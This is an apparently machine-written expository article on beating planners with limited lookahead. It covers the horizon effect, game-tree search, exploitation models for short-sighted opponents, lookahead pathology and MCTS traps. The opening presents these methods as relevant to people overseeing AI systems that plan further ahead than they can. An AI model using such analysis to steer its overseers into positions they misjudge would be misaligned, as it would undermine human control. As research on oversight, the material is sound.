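# Deliberately raising complexity to defeat planners with limited lookahead

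## How planners look ahead and where their view ends

Complexity inflation means deliberately making a situation harder to plan in, even at some disadvantage to oneself, because the opponent will probably be hurt more. Chess masters playing against computers have steered towards positions where they expected the program to plan badly, and defenders of computer networks do something related when they plant decoys for intruders. The idea also applies to overseeing AI systems, where people may have to check or correct a system that plans further ahead than they can.

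The tactic depends on all planners having limited lookahead, meaning they can work out only some of the possible actions and replies before choosing. Lookahead takes time and computing power, so a planner has to stop somewhere and estimate what lies beyond. If the decisive events fall past that point, or where the estimate is wrong, a weaker opponent may beat a planner that is better in most other respects. Game-playing programs are the clearest case because their search rules are explicit and researchers can measure how far ahead they search.

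### Searching a game tree

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen from a given position. The position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, where the opponent's replies branch again. One move by one player is a ply, a term Arthur Samuel introduced in 1959 (Marsland, 1986, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*). The branching factor is the average number of options at each turn, about 35 in chess.

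Minimax assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. In a tree of two plies, White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 2 and 9. Black would answer A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 2, so White should play A, even though the largest number in the tree is under B. A chess program can rarely follow the tree to the end of the game. It stops at some depth, estimates the worth of the positions there with an evaluation function, which is a formula based on features such as the pieces left on the board, and applies minimax to the estimates. Shannon (1950) laid out this scheme in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and it became the basis of most early programs.

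Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that A guarantees 3, and then finds that Black can hold B to 2, it can drop B without examining the reply worth 9. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With the worst order it saves nothing, as the University of St Andrews' *Theoretical Results* notes. With the best move always first, a search of depth D with W moves per position needs to evaluate only W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 end positions instead of W^D (the brackets round D/2 up and down). Marsland credits this result to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For four plies of chess, that is 2,449 positions instead of 1,500,625.

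Monte Carlo tree search judges positions by sampling. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes its four steps: the program follows the tree down to a part worth more effort, adds a position there, plays the game out from it to get an estimate, and passes the result back up the branch. Over many rounds the tree grows deeper where the moves look promising. In the two-ply example, random replies by Black would make B look better at first, with an average of 5.5 against 4 for A. Later rounds favour the replies that serve Black, and B's average sinks towards 2. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) cites a proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári that the standard version converges on the right answer. But a real program runs out of time first, and it can miss a trap, a position reached by a plausible move from which the opponent can force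 a win. Newer versions, which *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews, replace the play-out with an estimated value for the new position.

A planner can look ahead without building an explicit search tree. The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero can propose a move from the current board alone, without search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) replaced parts of this network's internal activity with activity from a slightly altered board and measured how far the probability of the right move fell. He also trained small classifiers to read future moves out of the network. He found traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, counting both sides' moves. The trace of the seventh move was faint, and that depth appears to be near the limit. The strength of the effect varied greatly with the type of position.

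### The horizon effect

A depth-limited program can account for what happens after its last ply only through its evaluation function. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the "horizon effect", the errors that result when the decisive consequence lies just past the depth searched. Programs of the time already had a partial safeguard called quiescence search, which played out any remaining captures at the last ply before evaluating, to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange.

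Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, showed why quiescence search fails with an example in the first chapter of his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), which is a reworked version of the paper. White's bishop is lost. If it retreats, Black traps it by advancing a pawn, and a three-ply search detects the loss. The program then finds a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three plies. No capture wins the bishop in the final position, and the quiescence search leaves out the pawn advance that traps it because that move is not a capture. The program therefore evaluates the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

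One move later the threat is still there, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop, which again delays the loss past the third ply. Berliner had watched programs continue this way for five or six moves, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive one, in which a program takes a gain too early when waiting would make it larger. In one of his positions, White can advance a pawn at once and win a knight for it, but must then give checkmate with a bishop and knight, which is laborious. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, the pawn would become a queen without Black having the option to trade the knight for it. A program that searches three plies ahead takes the knight. An opponent can exploit the positive effect too, by offering a small, immediate gain.

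Searching a little deeper moves the problem but doesn't remove it. Some programs of the early 1970s extended their preferred line by two more plies. Berliner points out that this exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but misses threats that take two. Marsland gives a position in which even an eight-ply search can show Black saving the queen by giving up four pawns, when the queen is lost anyway. Later programs extended the search selectively, following captures and other forcing moves well past the nominal depth. By 1997, David Eppstein's UC Irvine lecture notes *Which nodes to search?* described the horizon effect as something that "used to be an easy way to win games against computers".

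### How far a billion positions reach

Suppose a planner can examine N positions before it moves, and each position offers b options. A full search to depth d covers about b^d positions, so the planner reaches a depth of log N / log b. Ideal alpha-beta search needs to cover only about b^(d/2) positions, so it reaches about twice as far. The results for a billion positions are below. The checkers figure uses a branching factor of 6.4, taken from University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) course slides.

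| Options per turn | Full search | Ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (checkers) | 11.2 plies | 22.3 plies |
| 35 (chess) | 5.8 plies | 11.7 plies |
| 70 (chess with twice the options) | 4.9 plies | 9.8 plies |

Doubling the options at every turn would be a drastic change to any real game, but it shortens the planner's lookahead by only one ply with full search or two with alpha-beta. Recovering that depth would take about 57 times the budget. Delaying a consequence is far more effective. A delay of ten moves by each side puts the event twenty plies further away, and at 35 options per turn even ideal alpha-beta needs 35^10 (about 2.8 quadrillion) times the budget to reach it.

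Real engines search some lines much more deeply than others. Stockfish 18, a free chess engine released in 2026, examines over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, so a billion takes it about two seconds. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a processor benchmark built on an earlier version, explains that the program extends interesting lines and reduces or entirely discards doubtful ones. A user's log in the Lichess thread *Stockfish 18 is here!* shows a nominal depth of 60 plies after about 5.5 billion positions, where the formula gives 12.6. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, sometimes reached 40 plies, according to UMass Amherst's *Adversarial Search* (2011). The formula therefore gives the depth to which a planner can cover every line, and a good selective search follows the main lines several times deeper. It may still miss a strong move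 that looks bad for long enough to be discarded.

For this reason, no single depth describes a modern planner. Its effective horizon is the depth beyond which it can no longer predict consequences reliably, given its budget and the current situation. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives the term a separate, exact definition for reinforcement learning. A simple planner tries every action sequence of length k and follows each with m random play-outs, where m is the number it needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m over all depths k, where A is the number of actions.

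### Three meanings of complexity

People who speak of "complicating" a position can mean more options, later consequences or unfamiliar positions, and these affect a planner differently.

Adding options widens the search tree. By the arithmetic above, this does little to hinder a planner with a large search budget, and even less if most of the added options are poor, because a selective search discards them with little computation.

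Delaying the event that matters lengthens the path a planner must search to find it. This is the mechanism of the horizon effect, and the computation required grows exponentially with the delay. This is hard to arrange because the event must be unavoidable, or the planner will have time to detect and escape it, and the path to it must look unremarkable enough that a selective search does not follow it.

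Unfamiliar positions cause errors in the planner's evaluation. The planner reaches the critical position in its search but misjudges it, so searching deeper may not help. The standard example in chess is the fortress, where one side is far behind in material but the other cannot break through. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) examines one in which White has a queen against a bishop and cannot win against correct defence. The engine Rybka put White's advantage between 6.74 and 6.80 at every search depth from 2 to 20 plies, a margin that would normally mean an easy win. A few moves earlier, the leading programs of the day all chose to capture Black's queen, which led to this fortress, and passed over a slower plan that wins. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than its predecessors. A single software release can fix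 this kind of weakness, so a strategy that depends on it is unreliable.

A neural network's learned preferences can also override its own lookahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied this in puzzles that Leela's network failed to solve, even though it gave more than half of its probability to each later move of the solution once someone had played the earlier correct moves.

### Why the weaker side needs extra sight

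Complexity also shortens the weaker side's lookahead. Suppose one planner can examine a billion positions and another a thousand. With ideal alpha-beta and 35 options per turn, they reach 11.7 and 3.9 plies. With 70 options, they reach 9.8 and 3.3. The gap narrows from 7.8 plies to 6.5, but the stronger planner still looks exactly three times as far, because the ratio of the two depths equals the ratio of the logarithms of the budgets, regardless of the number of options. Delay does no better by itself. Neither planner can see an event 28 plies away, and the weaker one cannot tell whom it will favour. Limiting both sides' lookahead may still appeal to a player who would otherwise certainly lose, but the result then depends on who judges positions better without search, and that may again be the stronger side.

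In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch found that complexity also leads people to misperceive the value of their options. Their model's predictions held up in data on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players.

The weaker side therefore needs a way to know how the complicated line ends without out-searching the opponent. Pattern knowledge once provided this. Berliner describes a combination, played by a former world champion during a simultaneous exhibition on twenty boards, that begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in checkmate 19 plies later. He estimated that 99% of masters would find it, while programs that examined ten or more moves at every turn searched only about five plies ahead. The line is long but has few branches, since most of Black's replies are forced. At an average of 1.5 options per turn, a 19-ply tree has only about 2,200 end positions.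 Programs can now find such lines through selective search. *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (Friedel, 2020) describes current programs searching 30 to 40 plies deep within seconds on a study that a 1983 machine could not solve.

A player can also exploit knowledge of how the opponent searches. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (2020), a republished 1983 article by the chess journalist Frederic Friedel, shows how to draw a lost endgame against a popular chess computer. If Friedel, playing White, captures Black's stranded knight at once, Black's king escorts its pawns and wins. Friedel moved his king away instead. The capture was now within the machine's search but close to its edge, so the machine gave up a pawn to delay the capture beyond the search limit. Friedel took the pawn and kept his king at the right distance, and the machine gave up another, after which Black could no longer win. The king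 move would have been pointless against a competent human. It worked because Friedel had an opponent model, a description of how the other side searches and errs. He knew that a machine at this playing level would give up material to postpone a loss, and roughly how near the loss had to be.

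## Game theory: playing against someone who sees only a few moves ahead

Friedel drew his lost endgame because he knew how one particular machine searched. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, can analyze the use of such knowledge more generally. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) gives the fullest account of how a player should use a complete description of a short-sighted opponent, and how much that description is worth.

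### An opponent with a fixed search depth

The model has two players. The exploiter is fully rational and has unlimited computing power. The other player looks a fixed number of moves ahead, k, and has an evaluation function h that assigns a number to every position. The game may hide information, as poker hides the opponent's cards, so a player cannot always tell which of several positions the game has reached. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. In chess, every information set contains a single position.

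When the limited player has to move at an information set I, she chooses from the actions

A*(I) = arg max over a of { max over σ of Σ_s P(s | I) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, σ) · h(s′) }

where s stands for the positions in I, s′ for the positions k moves further on, and σ for her own plan for any moves she makes in between. In words, she weighs the positions she might be in by their likelihood, follows each action k moves forward on the assumption that she will play well on the way, and averages h over the positions where she arrives. She takes an action with the highest average. The exploiter's moves and chance events enter through the probabilities, so the model credits her with knowing the exploiter's strategy as far as she can see. Past that point she has only h.

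In the two-ply tree from the previous section, suppose White looks one move ahead (k = 1) and h rates a position by the average value of Black's replies. She rates A at 4 and B at 5.5, so she plays B, and Black answers with the reply worth 2. With k = 2, she would foresee that reply and play A, which guarantees her 3.

A player with limited lookahead may drop a plan that looked best earlier, because a few moves later she sees deeper into the game tree. The exploiter can therefore lead her to a position by offering a prospect that she will never pursue.

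Kroer and Sandholm model the game between the exploiter and the limited player in two ways. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With a commitment, or Stackelberg, strategy, the exploiter fixes his whole strategy first and the limited player responds to it. Their algorithms deal with commitment because they assume the limited player can't reason about the whole game, which she would have to do to work out her part of an equilibrium.

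### How hard the best exploitation is to find

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which here is the number of positions in the game tree. Nobody knows such an algorithm for NP-hard problems or for PPAD-hard ones (a class that includes the general problem of finding a Nash equilibrium), and most researchers doubt that one exists. Kroer and Sandholm's results depend on how far the limited player looks ahead, whether she faces hidden information, and how she chooses between actions she rates equally.

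| The limited player | Nash equilibrium | Best commitment strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the position, looks one move ahead, breaks ties by a fixed rule or against the exploiter | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Knows the position, looks one move ahead, breaks ties in the exploiter's favour | Polynomial time | No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best result, unless P = NP |
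| Looks two or more moves ahead | PPAD-hard | NP-hard |
| Cannot tell some positions apart | PPAD-hard | NP-hard, even with one-move lookahead (proved for information sets of six positions) |

Exploiting an opponent who looks only one move ahead is easy because the exploiter can't influence which actions look best to her. She takes the action with the highest immediate value, and he computes the best reply. Once she looks two moves ahead, she also considers his next move, so he has to choose it partly for its effect on her decision.

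The proof for two-move lookahead turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy them all. In the game, chance first picks a clause. The limited player can walk away, which gives her 2/3 and the exploiter 0, or she can point to one of the three variables in the clause. The exploiter then declares that variable true or false without knowing which clause chance picked. He receives 1 either way, and she receives 1 if the declaration satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise.

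She can foresee his declaration, so she points to a variable only if he has committed to satisfying the clause with probability at least 2/3. He cannot make a variable true with that probability and also make it false with that probability, so he earns the full payoff of 1 only if his commitments contain a solution to the puzzle. An efficient method for finding the best commitment would therefore also solve 3SAT efficiently. The 7/8 bound comes from a similar game without the option to walk away, in which the exploiter's payoff equals the share of clauses he satisfies.

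These theorems are about finding the best possible exploitation in the worst case, so a trick that is merely profitable may still be easy to find, as Friedel's was. But the theorems show that the exploiter's problem can become hard as soon as the opponent looks two moves ahead, and a weaker agent is the least able to solve hard problems.

### Two small poker games

Kroer and Sandholm computed optimal commitment strategies for two simplified forms of poker to measure how much could be gained by exploitation. Kuhn poker has three cards, one betting round and 55 positions in its game tree. The other, which they call KJ, has two kings and two jacks, a second betting round after a shared card appears, and 199 positions. The limited player looked one or two moves ahead and broke ties against the exploiter.

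The short-sighted player's evaluation function was unusually good because it gave each position its expected value in an equilibrium of the full game, which such a player would not normally know. Kroer and Sandholm then added random errors of increasing size to these values and averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting. In one version, each evaluation had its own independent error. In the other, which they consider more realistic, the values of final outcomes were exact and errors accumulated with distance from the end of the game.

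In Kuhn poker, with the exploiter moving first and no errors in h, the limited player did worse than in equilibrium with one-move lookahead but just as well with two-move lookahead. As the errors grew, the exploiter's winnings rose steadily at both depths. In KJ with independent errors, one-move lookahead did much worse than two-move lookahead when the errors were small, and about equally badly when they were large. In the 2015 conference version, Kroer and Sandholm had instead reported that the second move of lookahead hurt the limited player in KJ. They no longer report this in the later version, so KJ is weak evidence that extra depth can do harm.

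The 2015 version also contains a counterexample, a small subtree that defeats a limited player whose values are all correct for an equilibrium. It starts with a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, in which the exploiter always expects a positive payoff, and adds a side branch that only he can enter. If he enters it, the limited player can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass the move back to him, and he then chooses between winning and losing a large amount α. In equilibrium she would end the game at 0, so he never enters the branch. Since play never reaches his last choice, an equilibrium may include any plan for it, even choosing to lose α.

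An evaluation function based on that equilibrium rates the last position as a gain of α for the player with limited lookahead. The exploiter enters the branch, she passes the move back because she expects that gain, and he takes α for himself instead. Her loss can be arbitrarily large, and Kroer and Sandholm extend the construction to any finite lookahead depth.

This trap relies on an equilibrium with a foolish plan in a part of the game that play never reaches. If h came from an equilibrium that requires sensible play everywhere, she would rate the position correctly and end the game at 0. Hidden information causes a more persistent problem. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) point out in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that correct equilibrium values are enough to reconstruct good play in games like chess, but not in games like poker. Poker programs with limited search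 therefore need a different method at the edge of their lookahead.

### What the exploiter has to know

These results measure how much more a stronger player can win by studying a weaker one. They don't show a weaker agent beating a stronger one, because the exploiter in the model has unlimited computing power. In a zero-sum game, he could secure the equilibrium value without knowing anything about his opponent.

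Finding the best strategy against a planner with limited lookahead can take far more computation than the planner uses. A player with one-move lookahead compares a handful of numbers. Computing the best strategy against her took up to 0.2 seconds in Kuhn poker and usually under two seconds in KJ. In Leduc poker, which has 1,935 positions, almost ten times as many as KJ, the program had found no answer after two hours.

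The exploiter also knows k and h exactly. Kroer and Sandholm call this a potential weakness of their approach, since an exploiter who is wrong about h can end up being exploited. An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, and departing from it to punish an expected error gives up that protection. Friedel had little to lose because his position was already lost, but a player in an even position risks more.

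Kroer and Sandholm suggest applications in which the victim is unlikely to retaliate, such as scheduling ticket inspections against passengers who decide one trip at a time, or steering a biological process that adapts one step at a time. In later work with Gabriele Farina, they extended the method to an exploiter who is uncertain about h and plans for the worst case.

### When neither side sees to the end

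Other models limit both players' lookahead, so they address more directly whether a weaker planner can win. Researchers can also use them to test the tactic's underlying assumption that seeing further is an advantage.

The economist Philippe Jehiel proposed an early model of players with limited foresight in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995). Two players take turns indefinitely. Each forecasts a fixed number of coming moves and chooses the action with the best average payoff over that period. One player may look further ahead than the other. In equilibrium, these forecasts are correct. Jehiel proved that such an equilibrium always exists when the players have finitely many actions, and that play settles into a cycle.

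Longer foresight can hurt in this model. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, gives an example in which player 1 chooses between U and D, player 2 chooses between L and R, and player 2 sees one period ahead. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

If player 1 is myopic and considers only the present payoff, play settles on D and L, and player 1 earns 3 per period. Player 2 would earn 6 by switching to R, but is deterred because a myopic player 1 would respond with U, which leaves player 2 with 2. A far-sighted player 1 correctly expects player 2 to return to L next, so he stays with D, which earns him 1 and then 3, instead of switching to U, which would earn him 2 and then 1. Without the threat of U, player 2 can alternate between L and R, and player 1's average payoff falls to 2.

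Short foresight can also help both players. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), it sometimes leads to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by betraying the other.

These examples depend on the players having partly common interests. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with perfect foresight can always secure the equilibrium value, so he cannot do worse than with a shorter horizon, at least against an opponent who also has perfect foresight. Jehiel calls this a rather weak argument for foresight, because it doesn't cover an increase in lookahead from, say, five moves to ten, or an opponent whose foresight is also limited. It therefore doesn't cover chess programs and their human opponents, since both have limited lookahead.

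Jehiel also objects to models in which planners abandon their own plans, as Kroer and Sandholm's limited player may. Someone who played the same game repeatedly would notice the habit and stop relying on such plans. The players in his model therefore forecast their own moves as well as their opponents', although this does not always improve the result. In one of his examples, a planner settles for a payoff of 1 because it foresees that it would drop a plan that seemed to be worth 2. Dropping the plan would also have led to 2, but the planner could not see quite that far ahead.

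The computer scientist Paolo Turrini gives opponent models a larger role in *Computing Rational Decisions In Extensive Games With Limited Foresight* (2016). Each player sees only part of the game tree and has beliefs about what the others can see, how they evaluate it, what they believe about everyone else, and so on. Each player then chooses the best response to these beliefs. Turrini proved that a solution always exists and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, despite the long chains of beliefs.

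One of the conditions, which Turrini treats as a natural constraint, is that a player cannot credit an opponent with seeing any part of the game that the player cannot see. This matters a good deal for a weaker player, because a far-sighted player can model a short-sighted one in full, but the short-sighted player can at most assume that the opponent sees equally far.

Seeing further does not always help in this framework. Players estimate the value of the furthest positions they can see by averaging over sampled continuations, as in basic Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose a safe move is worth 5, while a risky move lets the same player choose between two positions. The opponent then picks the outcome, which is 0 or 12 in the first position and 0 or 2 in the second. A player who sees one move ahead averages the four outcomes to 3.5 and correctly plays safe. A player who sees two moves ahead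 values the first position at 6 and makes the risky move, and the opponent picks 0.

In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022), the economist Jeevant Rampal models players who each see a certain number of stages ahead, do not know how far their opponent sees, and revise their beliefs about this as the game goes on. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) applies the idea to a game with a box of nine items. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items, and whoever removes the last one loses. The second player can always win by answering each removal of n items with 4 − n. However, winning pays 200 units to the second player and 500 to the first, while losing pays 50 to either. An expert who could go second and win may therefore prefer to go first and hope the opponent makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is p, the expected payoff from going first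 is 500p + 50(1 − p), which is at least 200 when p is at least one third.

In the model, the most short-sighted type of player removes items at random while five or more are left. With nine items, that player must find the right move once and fails two times in three, so the expert should gamble if the chance of facing this type is at least 50%. With thirteen items, the player must find the right move twice and fails eight times in nine, so the threshold falls to 37.5%. A longer game therefore makes the gamble worthwhile even when the expert is less sure of facing this type. For the same reason, an expert in a losing position may remove just one item at a time, to keep the opponent as far from the end as possible.

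This is a pure form of complexity inflation, but the expert who benefits from it is the stronger planner and is weaker only in position. Intermediate foresight can also be a handicap. Rampal's middle type plays perfectly once the order of moves is settled, but it always asks to go first because it doesn't see the advantage of going second. When a perfect opponent asks to go second and a coin toss decides whose request counts, the model's strategies give this type 50 units and the most short-sighted type an average of 62.5.

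*On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) examines how well a group of players does as a whole when they all search to the same depth. The effect of lookahead differs across the several standard economic games it covers. In auctions for search advertising, looking two moves ahead guarantees a result within a constant factor of the best possible, while myopic bidding can end arbitrarily badly. In basic-utility games, a class of resource-sharing problems, extra lookahead can instead ruin a result that myopic play would have kept reasonably good.

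In a model of two competing firms, when both look two moves ahead instead of one, they produce 12.5% more and total social surplus rises by 5.5%. Customers gain, but the firms lose: assuming linear demand and no production costs, which reproduces both figures, each firm's profit falls by about 16%. If only one firm looks ahead, it can act as a market leader to which the other adapts. In the textbook version of that case, the leader earns 12.5% more than it would if both looked only one move ahead.

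A player can also look further ahead by preparing before the game begins. In *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, Orton considers a player who thinks for one second per move during the game but has prepared certain positions in advance at an hour per move. The player follows the prepared moves until they produce a clear advantage, then plays on without them. If the opponent is predictable, this lets a weak planner look as far ahead as it needs to without searching any better during play. Orton proved that the number of positions sufficient for such preparation grows exponentially with the entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of the positions where the advantage first appears. A stronger program can defend itself by varying its moves, though this means sometimes choosing a slightly worse one.

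### A race to the first mistake

These models give no simple rule for when a weaker planner should complicate the game. An invented contest, far simpler than any real game, makes the condition clearer. Two sides take turns, and the first to make a decisive mistake loses. On each turn the weaker side errs with probability p_w and the stronger side with probability p_s, and these chances stay the same throughout. The weaker side wins if the stronger side errs first, which for small probabilities happens in about

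p_s / (p_s + p_w)

of all games. The weaker side may be able to make the game more complex, which raises the error rates of both.

| | Weaker side's errors per turn | Stronger side's errors per turn | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 2% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Complex game, first case | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Complex game, second case | 20% | 1% | 5% |

At the higher error rates, who moves first matters somewhat. In the first complex case, the exact figure is 17% if the weaker side moves first and 21% if the stronger side does.

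The weaker side's odds of winning are p_s to p_w, so they depend only on the ratio of the two error rates. In the first complex case, the weaker side errs 10 times as often as before and the stronger side 25 times as often, which improves the weaker side's odds from 1 to 10 to 1 to 4. In the second, the weaker side again errs 10 times as often but the stronger side only 5 times as often, and the odds worsen to 1 to 20. Complexity helps the weaker side only if it multiplies the stronger side's error rate by more than its own. If it multiplies both equally, the game ends sooner but the odds stay the same.

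In the second complex case, the strong player blunders five times as often as before, but the weaker side's chances almost halve. An observer who watched only the strong player would wrongly conclude that the tactic works, so any test of complexity inflation has to measure the errors of both sides.

The formula does not imply that the favourable case is likely. A stronger planner often has more spare capacity for difficult positions, and its errors may grow more slowly than its opponent's. The weaker side needs a reason to expect otherwise, such as a known blind spot, a prepared line, or a type of position it understands from experience.

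### Complexity and variance

Underdogs often like risk for a different reason. A football team that is a goal down near the end sends its defenders forward, although this makes it more likely to concede again, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. The team gains from variance, the spread of possible results, and the tactic would make sense even if the opponents handled the open game just as well.

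Now suppose the race stops after 40 turns by each side, and the stronger side wins if nobody has made a decisive mistake by then. This is roughly the situation of a player who starts from a lost position. If the weaker side errs on 2% of its turns and the stronger side on 0.2%, the weaker side wins about 5.4% of games. If complexity triples both error rates, to 6% and 0.6%, it wins about 8.5%. The ratio of errors hasn't changed, but more games are decided by a mistake before the turns run out. Raising both rates in proportion can't lift the weaker side's chance above 9%, which is its chance in the race without a time limit. To exceed that, it has to change the ratio.

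Against an opponent who never makes a mistake, complexity gains nothing in a game without chance, because p_s remains zero however difficult the position becomes. Extra randomness can still help an underdog against such an opponent in a game with dice. A weaker player who scores better in wild games than in quiet ones may therefore be benefiting from variance alone.

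## Experiments on search programs: traps, and cases where more search hurts

In Turrini's example, a player who sees two moves ahead chooses worse than one who sees only one. Around 1980, computer scientists discovered that search programs can also choose worse the deeper they search, which they call lookahead pathology. A weaker player would gain if it could steer a game into positions where the stronger planner's extra lookahead does harm.

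### How deeper search can lead to worse choices

Suppose every position is won or lost for the player to move, the player always has two moves, and an evaluation function mislabels 10% of positions at random. A program that applies the function directly to its current position is wrong 10% of the time. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) calculates what happens if the program looks one ply ahead and applies minimax to the labels.

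| The two moves | The program misjudges the position if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | the function mislabels both | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | it mislabels the winning move and labels the losing one correctly | 9% |
| Both lose | it mislabels at least one | 19% |

Searching reduces the error when the player to move can win, but nearly doubles it when every move loses, because a single overrated move then makes the whole position look won. Zuckerman and his co-authors argue that every interesting game contains such positions, since otherwise the same side would always win.

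The overall effect depends on how often each case occurs. Beal's thesis *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999) reprints a calculation he published in 1980 for a model in which the proportion of won positions is the same at every depth. Each ply of search multiplied the error rate by 1.24 with two moves per position and by 2.82 with forty. With forty moves, an error rate of 0.1% would grow to about 0.8% after two plies. Beal called the result disappointing because programmers knew from experience that deeper search improved play.

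Dana Nau, who had found the effect independently, then showed it in a playable game in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau 1982). Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the ones, which is sensible because the player who moves last is more likely to win on a board with more of them.

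Nau looked at how often a search chose a winning move over a losing one with fourteen moves left in the game. A one-ply search chose correctly 60.1% of the time and a twelve-ply search 50.1%, no better than chance. Searching deeper led to more mistakes until thirteen plies, where the search was always right because it came close enough to the end of the game.

With three moves left, a one-ply search already chose correctly 94.7% of the time, so poor evaluation near the end of the game does not explain this. The deeper searches made worse choices even though they used much better estimates.

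### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau also built a version of the game without the pathology by changing only how the board is filled. He gave every branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random, and a square received a one if the values along the path to it summed to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have the same outcome. With fourteen moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a twelve-ply search.

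Beal reached a similar explanation in 1982 and tested it on chess endings with a king and pawn against a king. For each position, he checked whether all the available moves led to the same result. With the pawn at the edge of the board, they did in 17,773 of about 20,600 positions, compared with about 5,000 expected from a random distribution. Such clusters of moves with the same result help minimax because a player with several winning moves can misjudge one and still choose another. In Beal's revised model with 16 moves per position, search reduced errors once clusters made up more than about 30% of the tree. He estimated that they made up 70% to 80% in the pawn endings.

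Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the competing explanations together in simulations. Pathology was most likely under three conditions:

- The branching factor is high, so there are more chances for an overrated move to come out on top.
- Nearby positions have dissimilar values, so an error about one move is less likely to be harmless.
- The evaluation function is coarse, so it gives many different positions the same score and the program has to choose among them at random.

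Chess has a high branching factor but mostly avoids the other two conditions. A move changes only a small part of the board, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, and chess engines score positions in small fractions of a pawn. Pearl suggested that deeper search also helps in chess because some moves end the game abruptly. A search that reaches checkmate can replace an estimate with a certain result, and deeper searches reach more checkmates.

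The protection is incomplete, as deeper search led to worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in two chess endgames in the 2010 experiments, according to Zuckerman and colleagues, although it helped overall. A modified form of kalah, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, showed this pathology throughout the game when players had enough options per turn. Pathology can also occur without an opponent, and *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program looks for a route across a map.

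These experiments measured how often pathological positions occur, but did not test whether an opponent could find them and steer towards them. A planner can also defend itself if it has a rough estimate of how often its evaluations are wrong. Zuckerman and his colleagues built a version of minimax that tracks the likely error of each value and keeps the direct evaluation of a position wherever searching below it would be less reliable. In Pearl's game, with a 20% evaluation error and a seven-ply search, this version made over 20% more correct decisions than ordinary minimax. However, it has to visit positions that alpha-beta pruning would skip, so it searches less deeply in the same time.

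### Traps that sampling search misses

Monte Carlo tree search has a different weakness. Its standard version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · √(log n / n_a)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of visits to the position, and n_a is the number of times UCT has tried the move. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that UCT has rarely tried. The exploration constant c sets the balance between them.

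Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, asked why UCT had transformed computer Go but failed in chess. They call a trap level-k if the opponent's winning strategy is k plies deep, so a level-3 trap in chess lets the opponent force checkmate in two moves. A minimax search of k + 1 plies, starting before the move into the trap, always finds it.

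Ramanujan and his co-authors examined positions from 200 grandmaster games. After 47 plies, the player to move had at least one legal move into a trap of level 5 or lower in about 12% of the positions. This figure counts even foolish moves, so it overstates how often a competent player is in real danger. Even so, traps are common enough that a chess program has to be able to recognise them at every stage of the game. The researchers expected traps to be very rare in Go, where players win by territory and the game seldom ends suddenly, although trained adversaries later found other weaknesses in Go programs.

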